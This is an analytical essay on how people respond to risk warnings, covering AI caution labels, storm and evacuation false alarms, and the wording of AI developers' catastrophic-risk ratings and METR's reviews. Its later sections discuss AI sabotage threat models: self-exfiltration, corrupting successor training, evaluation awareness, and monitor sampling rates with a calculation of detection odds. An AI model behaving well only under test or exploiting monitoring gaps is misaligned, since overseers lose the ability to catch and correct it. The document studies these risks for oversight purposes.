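Most of this research is about weather, medicine or money. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested warnings about AI itself on 500 American adults. A control group of 116 saw only the usual "AI can make mistakes" line at the bottom of a chatbot's window. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example conversation. The cards came in four versions, some covering general risks of language models and others covering risks specific to health. Two of the versions also explained how the models work and why the risks arise. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

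The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, or by 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards lowered it by 0.26 standard deviations more than general ones. But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Their confidence score was 3.85, compared with 3.97 in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, and Zhou and colleagues had predicted an increase.

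Without the cards, people who understood language models less trusted them more. The cards narrowed this gap by lowering trust most among those who knew least. People who knew more about AI reported more confidence in their decisions if they had read the cards, while people who dislike analytical thinking reported less. A warning can thus make nonexperts, who may include board members, more wary without helping them decide what to do.

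One likely reason is that the cards described what could go wrong but not how often. Someone who learns that a chatbot may invent facts, but not whether it does so in 1 answer in 10 or 1 in 1,000, has reason to be suspicious but can't tell which uses are safe. Explaining how the models work made no significant difference to trust or confidence, much as explaining the software's method made little difference to Bolton and Katok's students. The experiment didn't include a version with failure rates, so it can't show whether numbers would have helped.

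It also can't show whether the warned participants made better decisions. Lower trust is an improvement only if trust was too high, and confidence in a decision is a poor guide to whether it is right. Participants may have distinguished between uses, since the cards reduced their preference for a chatbot over a web search when they had a medical question or needed help living with an impairment, but not when they wanted company. Companionship carries risks too, so this difference may reflect what people value in a chatbot more than how they judged its dangers.

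Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 127 papers which found that messages meant to frighten people work better when they also explain how to respond. That supports giving a board some advice along with the risk estimate. They also cite a finding that certifying an AI system raised people's trust before they used it and made them less vigilant, which should worry auditors.

### Senior officials and other professionals

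Most participants in these experiments were members of the public recruited online. Some were unusually good with numbers. In the volcano experiment, so many people scored nine or ten out of ten on a numeracy test that Jenkins and colleagues classed anyone who scored eight or less as "low". Participants also read only one short story, with no colleagues to consult and nobody to question.

Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, studied how British national security officials respond to intelligence produced partly by AI. They interviewed or held discussions with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials handled a fictional threat to an election using invented output from an AI classifier.

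The officials wanted considerable assurance about an AI system before they would base a decision on it. They trusted its findings more when non-AI intelligence supported them, and they trusted it more to spot events than to work out causes. Unlike an online participant who reads that lava has a 20% chance of reaching a city, a minister can ask for a second source. The officials' answers suggest that one well-worded number from a single evaluator might not be enough.

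Their technical knowledge varied greatly, so Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting the information in layers. Readers with no technical training should be able to understand the main assessment, with details of the system's performance available on request and an optional expert briefing before an important decision. They also recommend standard terms for describing the limitations of AI. A briefing would let an official ask what "low confidence" means, which no participant in the online experiments could do.

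Hughes and colleagues didn't compare formats, so the study has no effect sizes. All 16 officials took part in the same exercise, and they knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual. They were also judging information from an AI system about the world rather than how dangerous the system was. The exercise gives good reason to think that officials look for corroboration, but it can't show whether they would react to "unlikely" and "20%" as the public does.

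Professional training doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand probabilities. Padilla and colleagues describe a study in which gynaecologists learned that 1% of women have breast cancer, that mammograms are 90% accurate and that 9% of healthy women get a false alarm. When asked about a patient's chance of having cancer, 79% answered incorrectly. Most positive results are false, as with the test for rare faults in AI systems, and this is easier to see by counting people than by using percentages. Of every 1,000 women, about 98 test positive and only 9 of those have cancer. After training in this method, 87% of the gynaecologists correctly answered a question about a patient's odds. An AI evaluator could do the conversion for a board, so that it doesn't need the training, by writing "about 30 in every 1,000 offices like this one" beside "3%".

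## False alarms outside the laboratory: storms, evacuations and air traffic control

Participants in the experiments risked points or a few dollars by ignoring a warning, but people who ignore a tornado warning can die. About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, which is often enough to test for a cry wolf effect. The National Weather Service issues each warning for a particular area and period and advises most people to shelter immediately. If no tornado touches down there in that time, the Service counts the warning as false. The share of warnings that prove false, known as the false alarm ratio, varies from county to county, so researchers can compare counties with high and low ratios.

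Unlike LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting students, counties aren't randomly assigned more or fewer false alarms, and this weakens the comparisons between them. A county with a high false-alarm ratio may also have weaker storms or flimsier houses, and either could affect what people do or how many of them die.

### Tornado deaths and injuries

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared the casualties of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. When the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people (about one to three more for every ten deaths) and injured 14% to 32% more. The comparison allowed for how strong the tornado was, how often tornadoes struck the area and how much notice people had, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019).

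Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone sheltered, so deaths are only indirect evidence of a cry wolf effect. Some regions may have many false alarms and many deaths for separate reasons. The southeastern states, for example, have frequent short-lived tornadoes, which make false alarms a particular worry, and many mobile homes, which offer little protection. A statistical analysis can adjust for such differences only as far as it measures them.

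### What people said they did

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents of places that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning. They covered 17 events between 2008 and 2010 and completed the calls for each event within a month. For each 10-point increase in a county's false alarm ratio, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

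Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence linking false alarm ratios to protective behaviour, and they urged caution in interpreting it. One reason is that the ratio varied only between the 17 places, which also had different weather. Riley County, Kansas, had a tornado of the second-highest strength, while Denver had a false alarm, so Riley County residents had more reason to shelter, whatever their past experience of warnings. The analysis did not allow for the strength of the storm. Also, only 11% of the households in the sample took part, and people over 65 made up 31% of respondents but only 13% of the population.

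Lim and colleagues found no such effect in online surveys of about 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states, where a county's false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted after receiving an alert. The surveys were large enough to detect an effect of the size that Trainor and colleagues reported, so the two studies' results conflict. Within the 95% margin of error, the survey results are consistent with a fall of at most about 6% in the odds of acting for each 10-point rise in the ratio, compared with 18% in the telephone study. Lim and colleagues also adjusted for respondents' state, which removes some regional differences.

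Their study relied on people's memories of past tornadoes, which may have been less fresh than those in the telephone interviews. The average false alarm ratio was 87%, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. The surveys therefore compared people who received many false alarms with people who received even more, and can't show how people would respond if most warnings were correct.

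Contrary to the cry wolf effect, people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly *more* likely to say they had taken action, with odds about 8% higher for every 10 points. Lim and colleagues call this finding puzzling. Taking shelter may itself make people think false alarms are more common, since those who sheltered are more likely to remember that no tornado came than those who didn't. Lim and colleagues also cite a survey of students in Nebraska, which found that those who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

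### Trust and stated intentions

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people's views of the warning system's accuracy depended partly on the errors they had actually experienced and partly on their knowledge and demographic characteristics. People who thought the system less accurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. In a conference paper with the same title, Ripberger and colleagues (2013) describe matching warning records to an internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions.

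These results support every link in the cry wolf effect except the last, because they record what people said they would do rather than what they did. Someone who says they would shelter might instead go outside to look at the sky. Distrust could also come before the perception of false alarms, if people who dislike the government pay more attention to its mistakes. Trainor and colleagues found that people with more trust in their local weather providers thought false alarms were less frequent, and they acknowledge that trust and perceived frequency probably influence each other.

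Other work on intentions gives less support for a cry wolf effect. Demuth, Lazrus and colleagues (2022), reviewing the conflicting studies, cite a 2016 survey by Lindell and colleagues in which false alarms had no effect on intentions to shelter. The tornado studies show that the effect is possible but don't establish how large it is or that it occurs everywhere.

### Hurricane evacuations

In 1998, Dow and Cutter published a study of how people in the Carolinas had responded to repeated evacuation orders during the 1996 hurricanes. Trainor and colleagues summarise it as finding that false alarms did not significantly affect people's decisions to evacuate in later disasters. People might be expected to stay at home after a false alarm, because an unnecessary evacuation is much more expensive than an unnecessary trip to the basement. A family may have to pay for a hotel and lose several days'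 work.

This is better evidence about disruptive precautions than the tornado studies offer, but people who left for a second hurricane may have done so because it looked more dangerous than the first, even if they trusted the officials less. Hurricanes also approach over several days, with constant coverage, so residents can judge the threat for themselves. Following an AI evaluator's warning to switch off a hospital's appointments agent might be just as disruptive, but the manager wouldn't have that kind of coverage to judge the threat by.

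### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens and colleagues examined flight records for 495 of these alerts, 45% of which were false. Centres with more false alerts had more cases in which controllers did not respond. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers were ignoring true alerts or responding more slowly, and concluded that there was no cry wolf effect.

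This is the only one of these field studies to measure recorded responses instead of casualties or what people said. But its result has a clear alternative explanation, which is that the controllers didn't depend on the alerts. They could see the same aircraft on their own screens and often changed a plane's course before the alert came. An engineer who monitors an AI agent and can read its logs is in a similar position, unlike a board member who has only a written warning.

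### Why experiments find the effect more easily

In most of the experiments, participants learned straight away whether each warning had been correct, but people outside the laboratory often have little idea. The National Weather Service doesn't tell the public when a tornado warning has proved false, or publicise the annual ratio of false alarms. Participants in Lim and colleagues' surveys put the ratio at 39% on average, less than half the true figure, and their estimates didn't correlate with the records for their counties. In the telephone interviews, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, although the ratio was above 50% in most of the places. Many of them had just lived through a real tornado, which may have made false alarms seem rarer.

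In the telephone study, a high false alarm ratio was associated with less sheltering, but people's own estimates of how often alarms were false did not predict what they did. This makes the main result harder to explain. Perhaps repeated false alarms make people less responsive even if they don't keep count, or perhaps the storms and places differed in ways that the analysis did not account for.

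People also disagree about what a false alarm is. Trainor and colleagues asked their respondents to describe one and sorted the answers.

| Description of a false alarm | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A reasonable warning about something that did not happen as predicted | 41.1% |
| A warning given without good cause | 35.2% |
| Don't know, or no clear answer | 8.5% |
| A test or malfunction of the warning system | 6.8% |
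| Nothing happened, with no further explanation | 6.1% |
| There is no such thing as a false alarm | 2.3% |

A tornado warning counts as false in the official statistics if the tornado touches down just outside the warned area, but a resident who sees the damage on the news may decide that the forecasters were right. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) argue in *False alarms and close calls* that forecasters should get credit for such near misses in the statistics. But Trainor and colleagues suggest that some people treat a warning as wrong even if the tornado hits another community within the warned area. In contrast, participants in an experiment who see "no freezing" on a screen don't have to interpret the outcome.

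AI warnings leave more room for interpretation than either. If an evaluator warns that an agent may delete records, and engineers later stop it halfway through, the hospital could conclude that the warning was right or that the safeguards are sufficient. *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note by Mackie from University College London's Warning Research Centre, recommends explaining publicly why each false alarm or near miss occurred. She reports that people who understand the reason for a false alarm usually respond just as well to the next warning.

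Another difference is that a warning is rarely the only information people have. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) notes that people almost always delay before protecting themselves after an alert. Many use the time to check with others. When Hawaii mistakenly issued a ballistic missile alert in 2018, residents conferred with their neighbours, searched online and noticed that they couldn't hear air raid sirens, according to Nautilus. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, 55% said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before deciding whether to act on the next warning. If other sources confirm the danger, people may still take shelter even though they trust the original source less.

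False alarms about tornadoes may also cause little resentment. Participants said they felt much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. They had usually lost only a little time. The students who salted imaginary roads were in no real danger, so they had no reason to feel relieved. A hospital that shuts down its AI agent because of a false alarm and runs appointments by hand for a week could be both relieved and annoyed, and the annoyance may last longer if a competitor kept its agent running without trouble.

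Field studies are also less precise than laboratory experiments. A researcher can give one group three times as many false alarms as another and hold everything else constant, while survey respondents also differ in the storms they faced, their houses, their families and their memories, which can hide the effect. A survey that finds no cry wolf effect is therefore weaker evidence than a well-designed experiment with the same result.

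### A siren that is always wrong

If these explanations are correct, a cry wolf effect should be easier to see in places where everyone knows the warning record and no warning has ever come true. Carnation, Washington, a town of about 2,000 people below a large dam, nearly fits that description. In July 2020 its siren sounded for more than 40 minutes while a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. Residents tried to flee along blocked roads until they learned that a crew working on the system had set it off by accident. This false alarm was the first of eight in four years.

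Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and found that nobody else was coming. A resident who had feared for her life in 2020 said she would now wait to find out if an alarm was real. But the director of the town's senior centre said the false alarms had left it better prepared. People were also divided after the Hawaiian missile alert. Some said they would take more precautions next time, while at least one said he could never trust the agency again.

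The mayor's account is anecdotal. Some residents may have gone to higher ground elsewhere, and others may have quickly learned online that the alarm was false. The alarms also came from faulty equipment rather than mistaken forecasts, so ignoring them was more reasonable than ignoring a forecaster who gives honest odds. Even so, Carnation is a better comparison for AI catastrophe warnings than tornado country. A southeastern county with the average figures in Lim and colleagues' surveys received about 13 tornado warnings in five years, of which one or two were correct. Those correct warnings remind people why they should listen. Warnings about a catastrophe that has never happened can't do this, and a board that receives one warning a year can easily count how many have come to nothing.

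A single false alarm about a severe hazard doesn't necessarily destroy the reputation of the officials who raised it. Ardid and colleagues describe the evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano in 1976–77, which people later judged justified although the feared eruption did not come. By contrast, failures to warn before the eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz, Ontake and Whakaari led to lasting criticism. These cases suggest that officials who avoid every false alarm may lose more credibility from one missed event, but because the cases were selected, they don't show how often false alarms are forgiven.

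In 2017, The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that American forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing a tornado warning. This reduced false alarms, but they missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons saw merit in the change because tornadoes are more likely to kill people in areas with many false alarms. Lim and colleagues instead advise undecided forecasters to issue the warning. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to know how many lives the missed warnings would have saved and how much compliance improves when false alarms fall.

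An AI evaluator would gain less from adopting the higher threshold, because her probability estimates for a catastrophe may all fall below it. The field evidence gives her more reason to explain each warning that is not borne out and to avoid unnecessary alarms about minor problems, which could exhaust her readers' patience.

### When the source of the warning sells the product

None of these studies involved warnings from an organization that profits from what it warns about, as AI developers do. A weather forecaster's false alarm usually looks like a mistake, though some people in the telephone interviews about tornado warnings described false alarms as lies. Critics already suspect AI developers of warning out of self-interest, so a developer's false alarm could look like advertising.

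Carnation is partly comparable because the city of Seattle owns both the dam and the siren, and Carnation bears the risk without getting any of the water, which goes to Seattle. However, the false alarms embarrassed the utility and gave it nothing to sell, so they aren't evidence of how people respond when a warning may benefit whoever issues it.

The studies are even less informative about reassurances from such a source. A tornado forecaster has no commercial reason to stay silent, but a developer that calls its model safe can start selling it. People who discount the developer's warnings as publicity might discount its reassurances even more, or they might accept them because they want to use the product. Storm research can't show which is more likely, and it gives no reason to assume that the public will tolerate mistakes from AI companies as it does from weather forecasters.

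## What developers and auditors write in their risk reports

AI developers usually rate risk in words. Anthropic has rated the risk that its models will act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It did so in the pilot report by Bowman and colleagues, the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and a company-wide Risk Report in August 2026.

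| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Low, later corrected to very low |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's models as of July 15 | Low |

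Small changes in these phrases are hard to interpret. Bowman and colleagues announced the 2025 rating as "not fully negligible", but in the full report Anthropic (2025) describes the same risk as "not completely negligible" in the summary and "not negligible" in the introduction. A reader who compares October with February therefore can't tell whether the missing "fully" means that the risk rose. The April wording gives the direction of change but not its size, so it would fit a risk that had doubled or one that had grown by 5%.

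The June correction shows that Anthropic treats "low" and "very low" as different levels. The system card's summary originally called the risk "low", but on June 25 Anthropic (2026) changed this to "very low" to match the detailed section. A board member who read the original summary in June and the Risk Report in August would have seen "low" in both and missed the only time Anthropic raised the level.

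### What "very low" refers to

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February rates four kinds of risk side by side. It rates both sabotage by a model and the risk of a model helping someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It rates the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risk from new types of weapon as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The report does not define these levels beside the ratings, and its next paragraph calls all four risks "low".

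That loose use of "low" can confuse attentive readers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, reports that the rating for automated research stayed at "low" in August, although the February table had it at "very low". The blogger may have taken "low" from the paragraph below the table.

Anthropic defines the event more precisely. In its February documents, sabotage means a model using powerful access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe, something like a threat to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. The Illinois Act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is much lower. A model that disabled a hospital network and killed 60 patients could meet the Illinois definition without affecting the risk that Anthropic rated. Anthropic warns readers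 about the difference and says it will address legal definitions in separate documents, but a state senator who sees only the rating "very low" won't know that the definitions differ.

The February report also has a number that might be mistaken for a probability of sabotage. Anthropic says it prioritizes sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50% or more in relative terms. If that likelihood were otherwise 4%, such sabotage would make it 6%. The 50% measures how bad the sabotage would be, not how likely it is. In this example, a 1% chance of sabotage would add 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000, to the risk of catastrophe, and a 5% chance would add 1 in 1,000, though Anthropic could describe either as "very low".

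Another number in the Opus 4.6 report is even easier to misread. Anthropic asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, to score each of its training exercises from 0 to 100 on how strongly it might encourage a model to seek power. None of the exercises that Opus 4.5 managed to grade scored above 18. These scores are a model's opinions of the exercises, not probabilities, so a score of 18 doesn't mean an 18% chance that a model will seek power.

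Anthropic said in 2025 that it gave no probability because its staff did not think they understood the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise estimate. This is a good reason not to write "0.7%", but it doesn't rule out a range or a list of the authors' separate estimates. In experiments by Jenkins and colleagues, a range protected a forecaster's credibility about as well as a single figure did. If the authors' estimates ran from 0.01% to 5%, a board would learn more from that spread than from the phrase they could all accept.

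The ratings also have no stated time period. Anthropic expects to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so a reader might assume that each rating covers the time until the next report. But sabotage could cause harm years after it happens, for instance if a model hid a flaw in the code used to train its successors. If "very low" meant a 1% chance in every six months, the chance of at least one such event in ten years would be about 18%, compared with 1% if the rating covered the whole ten years.

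Readers also need to know whether a rating describes marginal or absolute risk. Anthropic promises to discuss both the marginal risk, which is what its models add to the risk from other companies' models, and the absolute risk if every developer had similar models and practices. A company can honestly report a low marginal risk even when the absolute risk is high. If other models already gave an attacker most of the help he needed, one more would add little. The summary table has only one rating for each kind of risk, with no indication of whether it is marginal or absolute.

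Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, uses more exact language to describe capabilities. Anthropic will treat a model as having crossed the threshold for automating AI research if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress reaches double its expected rate, plausibly because of automation. A reader could in principle check either condition. For safety, by contrast, the policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that serious harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment.

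The policy went through five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and some of the definitions changed. For new types of weapon, the current threshold depends on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. The blogger thezvi thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other routes to the same weapon (*Anthropic Risk Report*). If a definition narrows while the rating stays at "low", the rating doesn't show that the danger stayed the same.

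Anthropic also downgraded one of its February verdicts in August because it had discovered an eleven-month gap in its safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap was open when Anthropic wrote the February report. Its "very low" rating described the safeguards it believed it had, and an outside reader couldn't have known that they were incomplete.

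### How the August report breaks down the risk

Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report on August 14. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its rating for "misalignment in high-stakes situations" from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Misalignment roughly means that a model's internal reasoning is unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles its developer set for it, and could influence what the model does. Honest mistakes and careless code don't count, so the rating wouldn't cover an agent accidentally wiping a hospital's appointments, however much harm that did.

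Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned reasoning after its safeguards have done their work. As thezvi explains, the company divides the main part of this total by three kinds of misalignment. Some misalignment is already known. Some may be unknown and pervasive, appearing across a wide range of tasks. The rest may be unknown and context-dependent, appearing only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind,

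risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

and the three results are added together. Anthropic then argues for a verbal rating of most of the factors.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? | How much harm would it do? | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Low expected harm | Likely |
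| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low expected harm, with less confidence | Likely |

This breakdown shows a nonexpert where Anthropic is least sure of itself. It also shows that much of the case depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to evade oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A board member with ten minutes to question the company could usefully spend all of that time on this claim.

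The breakdown makes the reasoning easier to follow, but she couldn't use it to calculate the risk. Suppose she takes "very unlikely" to mean between 1% and 10%, and "somewhat likely" to mean that safeguards would fail to prevent between 30% and 50% of the harm. Multiplying the low figures gives 0.3%, and multiplying the high ones gives 5%, about 17 times as much. She would also need to know how much harm pervasive misalignment would do, which Anthropic doesn't rate separately in any of its main claims.

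The factors also depend on one another. Thezvi rejects the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, because misalignment that widespread could remain unknown only if Anthropic's monitoring had already failed to find it. The safeguards should therefore be judged by how well they would work after such a failure, which is probably much worse than on an ordinary day. Anthropic relies partly on the same oversight to argue both that such misalignment is unlikely and that it would be caught, so one flaw in that oversight could lead it to underestimate both factors.

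Anthropic lists eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe, to show that it hasn't overlooked other dangers. For example, a model might copy itself to outside computers or corrupt the data used to train its successors. Thezvi considers the list useful but doubts that ruling out these eight is enough to rule out catastrophe. Anthropic designed its defences with these eight in mind, so their success against them is weak evidence that they would work against a danger nobody thought of.

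Anthropic's claims led it to a rating of "very low" for the risks they covered, but it reported "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Anthropic defined risk as expected harm, and doubts about an argument add to expected harm. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the argument is sound and the risk is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is flawed and the risk is 5%. The overall risk is then about 0.6%, six times what the argument alone suggests. On this view, the higher rating corrected for possible flaws in the argument, although the rud.is post describes it as a precautionary increase that the company's formal reasoning doesn't require.

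Thezvi agrees with the higher rating and gives a second reason for it. Anthropic separately gave a rating of "low" to the risk that somebody would deliberately make a model misaligned. The overall risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it couldn't have been rated "very low".

The August "low" therefore already includes some allowance for uncertainty. The February rating for new types of weapon, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", stated the uncertainty separately. A reader who adds a safety margin to both ratings would count the uncertainty twice in August, and a reader who adds none would ignore it in February.

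The most useful numbers in the August report describe the safeguards. According to rud.is, one of Anthropic's automated monitors checks 25% of the most consequential actions taken by common coding agents inside the company, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. The incidents that led to the higher rating all happened in the second category. Readers can use these rates to test one of Anthropic's arguments, which is that a model would have to misbehave many times before it did lasting harm, and that the company would catch it at least once.

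Suppose a model misbehaves in ten exchanges, and the monitor samples traffic at random and recognises any misbehaviour it sees. If it samples 25% of traffic, the chance of catching at least one of those exchanges is about 94%. If it samples 0.2%, the chance is about 2%, and the model would have to misbehave roughly 350 times before the chance reached 50%. Another monitor reads the model's side of 5% of some tool-using traffic, which raises the chance for ten exchanges to about 40% where it applies. So "likely to be mitigated" could be accurate for one part of the company but not for another.

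The public version also omits the details of some simple ways to disable Anthropic's monitoring, so that models and attackers won't learn them. Anthropic removed caveats about six of its ten main controls against model theft as well, without saying which six. These choices are defensible, but a reader who can't see the caveats should put less weight on the controls. According to rud.is, the verbal ratings are the least interesting part of the document. The descriptions of particular failures are more valuable because they make specific claims that somebody could prove wrong.

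### "High", "cannot rule out" and "Critical"

OpenAI's best-known safety labels, High and Critical, describe what a model can do. They are thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. In August it said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached Critical. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it called Astra its first Critical model for cybersecurity.

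The February decision was a precautionary designation, meaning that a developer treats a model as having reached a danger threshold because it can't show that the model hasn't. Under the cost-loss rule, this can be sensible even if the model is probably below the threshold, provided the safeguards are not too burdensome. If a later test showed that the model never had the capability, that would not make the designation a mistake, though a customer who had read "High" as a finding that the model had the capability might think OpenAI had raised a false alarm.

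The phrases commit their authors to very different things.

| Phrase | What the author is claiming | What would show the claim was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Very low but not negligible" | The remaining risk is small but above zero | A long record of comparable cases, which doesn't exist |
| "Low", because of uncertainty | The arguments support a lower level, but the author doesn't fully trust them | The same record |
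| "High", as a precaution | The model needs the safeguards for High | Evidence, available at the time, that the model was clearly below the threshold |
| "Cannot rule out Critical" | The tests so far don't exclude the capability | A convincing test, already done, that excluded it |
| "Critical" | The model has the capability | A sound test showing that it doesn't |

"Critical" is the boldest claim in the table because an outsider with access to the model could test it. "Cannot rule out" is the safest for the author, since neither a disaster nor a quiet year would contradict it. It is also likely to become less informative, because a developer can only rule out a capability with a test that the model fails, and fewer such tests remain. According to the rud.is post, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated: models now score too well for the tests to measure further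 progress. If the same happens elsewhere, developers will have to say that they cannot rule out dangerous capabilities in nearly every new model.

A purchasing manager who compares the two companies' labels could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Anthropic's "low" describes the harm left after safeguards, while OpenAI's "Critical" describes a capability regardless of safeguards, so the same model could deserve both labels. For example, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic blocks more dangerous requests in Fable 5 than it does in Mythos 5, which it offers only by invitation. Both would get the same capability label, even though releasing Mythos 5 to everyone would be much riskier than releasing Fable 5.

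Anthropic has no equivalent of OpenAI's cybersecurity label, so the manager couldn't solve the problem by looking one up. Anthropic doesn't formally rate offensive hacking in its Risk Reports, although rud.is judges it the biggest cause of the changes in August. Thezvi finds the omission odd but understands the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough. A nonexpert who sees "low" beside every category could wrongly assume that Anthropic had rated hacking low too.

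Even the capability thresholds leave room for judgement. Thezvi expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would adjust the threshold or otherwise ignore the result, and that if a model seemed dangerous but fell short, the developer would act as if it had crossed. That caution would protect the public, but because developers might also adjust a threshold after a model crosses it, readers can't treat the absence of a "Critical" label as proof that no model met the definition in force when testing began.

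### When a reviewer agrees with the rating but not the argument

An outside review ought to help readers who can't check a rating themselves, but its findings can be hard to summarise. METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in early 2026, with access to an unredacted copy and other private material. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

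METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's assessment concerned evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass Anthropic's assessment and might misbehave afterwards. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more that nobody had found.

METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but nobody had it on the day of release. A board must decide whether to approve a release without it, and METR's verdict would have been less reassuring at that point. Weeks of public use would probably expose a model that often misbehaved openly, but they reveal little about one that waited before misbehaving. Anthropic concedes in its own report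 that a model might in principle avoid any noticeable misbehaviour for many months, though it considers this very unlikely.

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in the February Risk Report, where the gap between rating and argument was wider. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low", relying partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR concluded that the survey was little evidence either way because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, before it could do all the work alone.

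METR agreed with the rating because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had used only the evidence in the report.

The headline "Outside reviewer agrees AI research risk is very low" would therefore have been accurate, but a legislator who saw only that might wrongly think that METR had checked Anthropic's reasoning and found it sound. "Outside reviewer finds AI company's evidence inadequate" would also have been accurate, but on its own it might have led the legislator to think, wrongly, that METR considered the model dangerous.

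A reader who mistakes an evaluator's agreement with a developer's conclusion for an endorsement of its method will trust the developer's next report too much. Suppose a company tells a hospital that its appointments agent is safe because five employees found it reliable. An evaluator runs 1,000 test bookings, finds no serious faults and agrees that the agent is safe. A year later the company releases a more powerful agent and again cites five satisfied employees. The evaluator's earlier agreement doesn't help the hospital judge the new agent, because she tested only the old one. If she had endorsed the company's method, the hospital could reasonably rely on that method again.

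Two organizations can also agree on a verbal risk level while disagreeing about the probability. METR and Anthropic both accepted "very low but not negligible", but they may have meant different things by it, as Sherman Kent's colleagues did by "serious possibility". If Anthropic's staff meant a chance of 1 in 10,000 and METR's reviewers meant 1 in 100, their estimates differed by a factor of 100. If each had published even a rough range, readers would know whether METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic's estimate or only with its wording.

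METR reviewed two versions of each document because Anthropic planned changes after seeing its comments. METR recommends that people read its review of the original. This is good advice for anyone judging the developer, because the original shows what Anthropic considered good enough to send before an expert pointed out the faults.

A reader also needs to know how closely the reviewer looked. The assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues would help, but a busy reader could mistake "level 1" for a low level of danger, so the reviewer would have to explain the level in a sentence such as "we relied heavily on information from the company".

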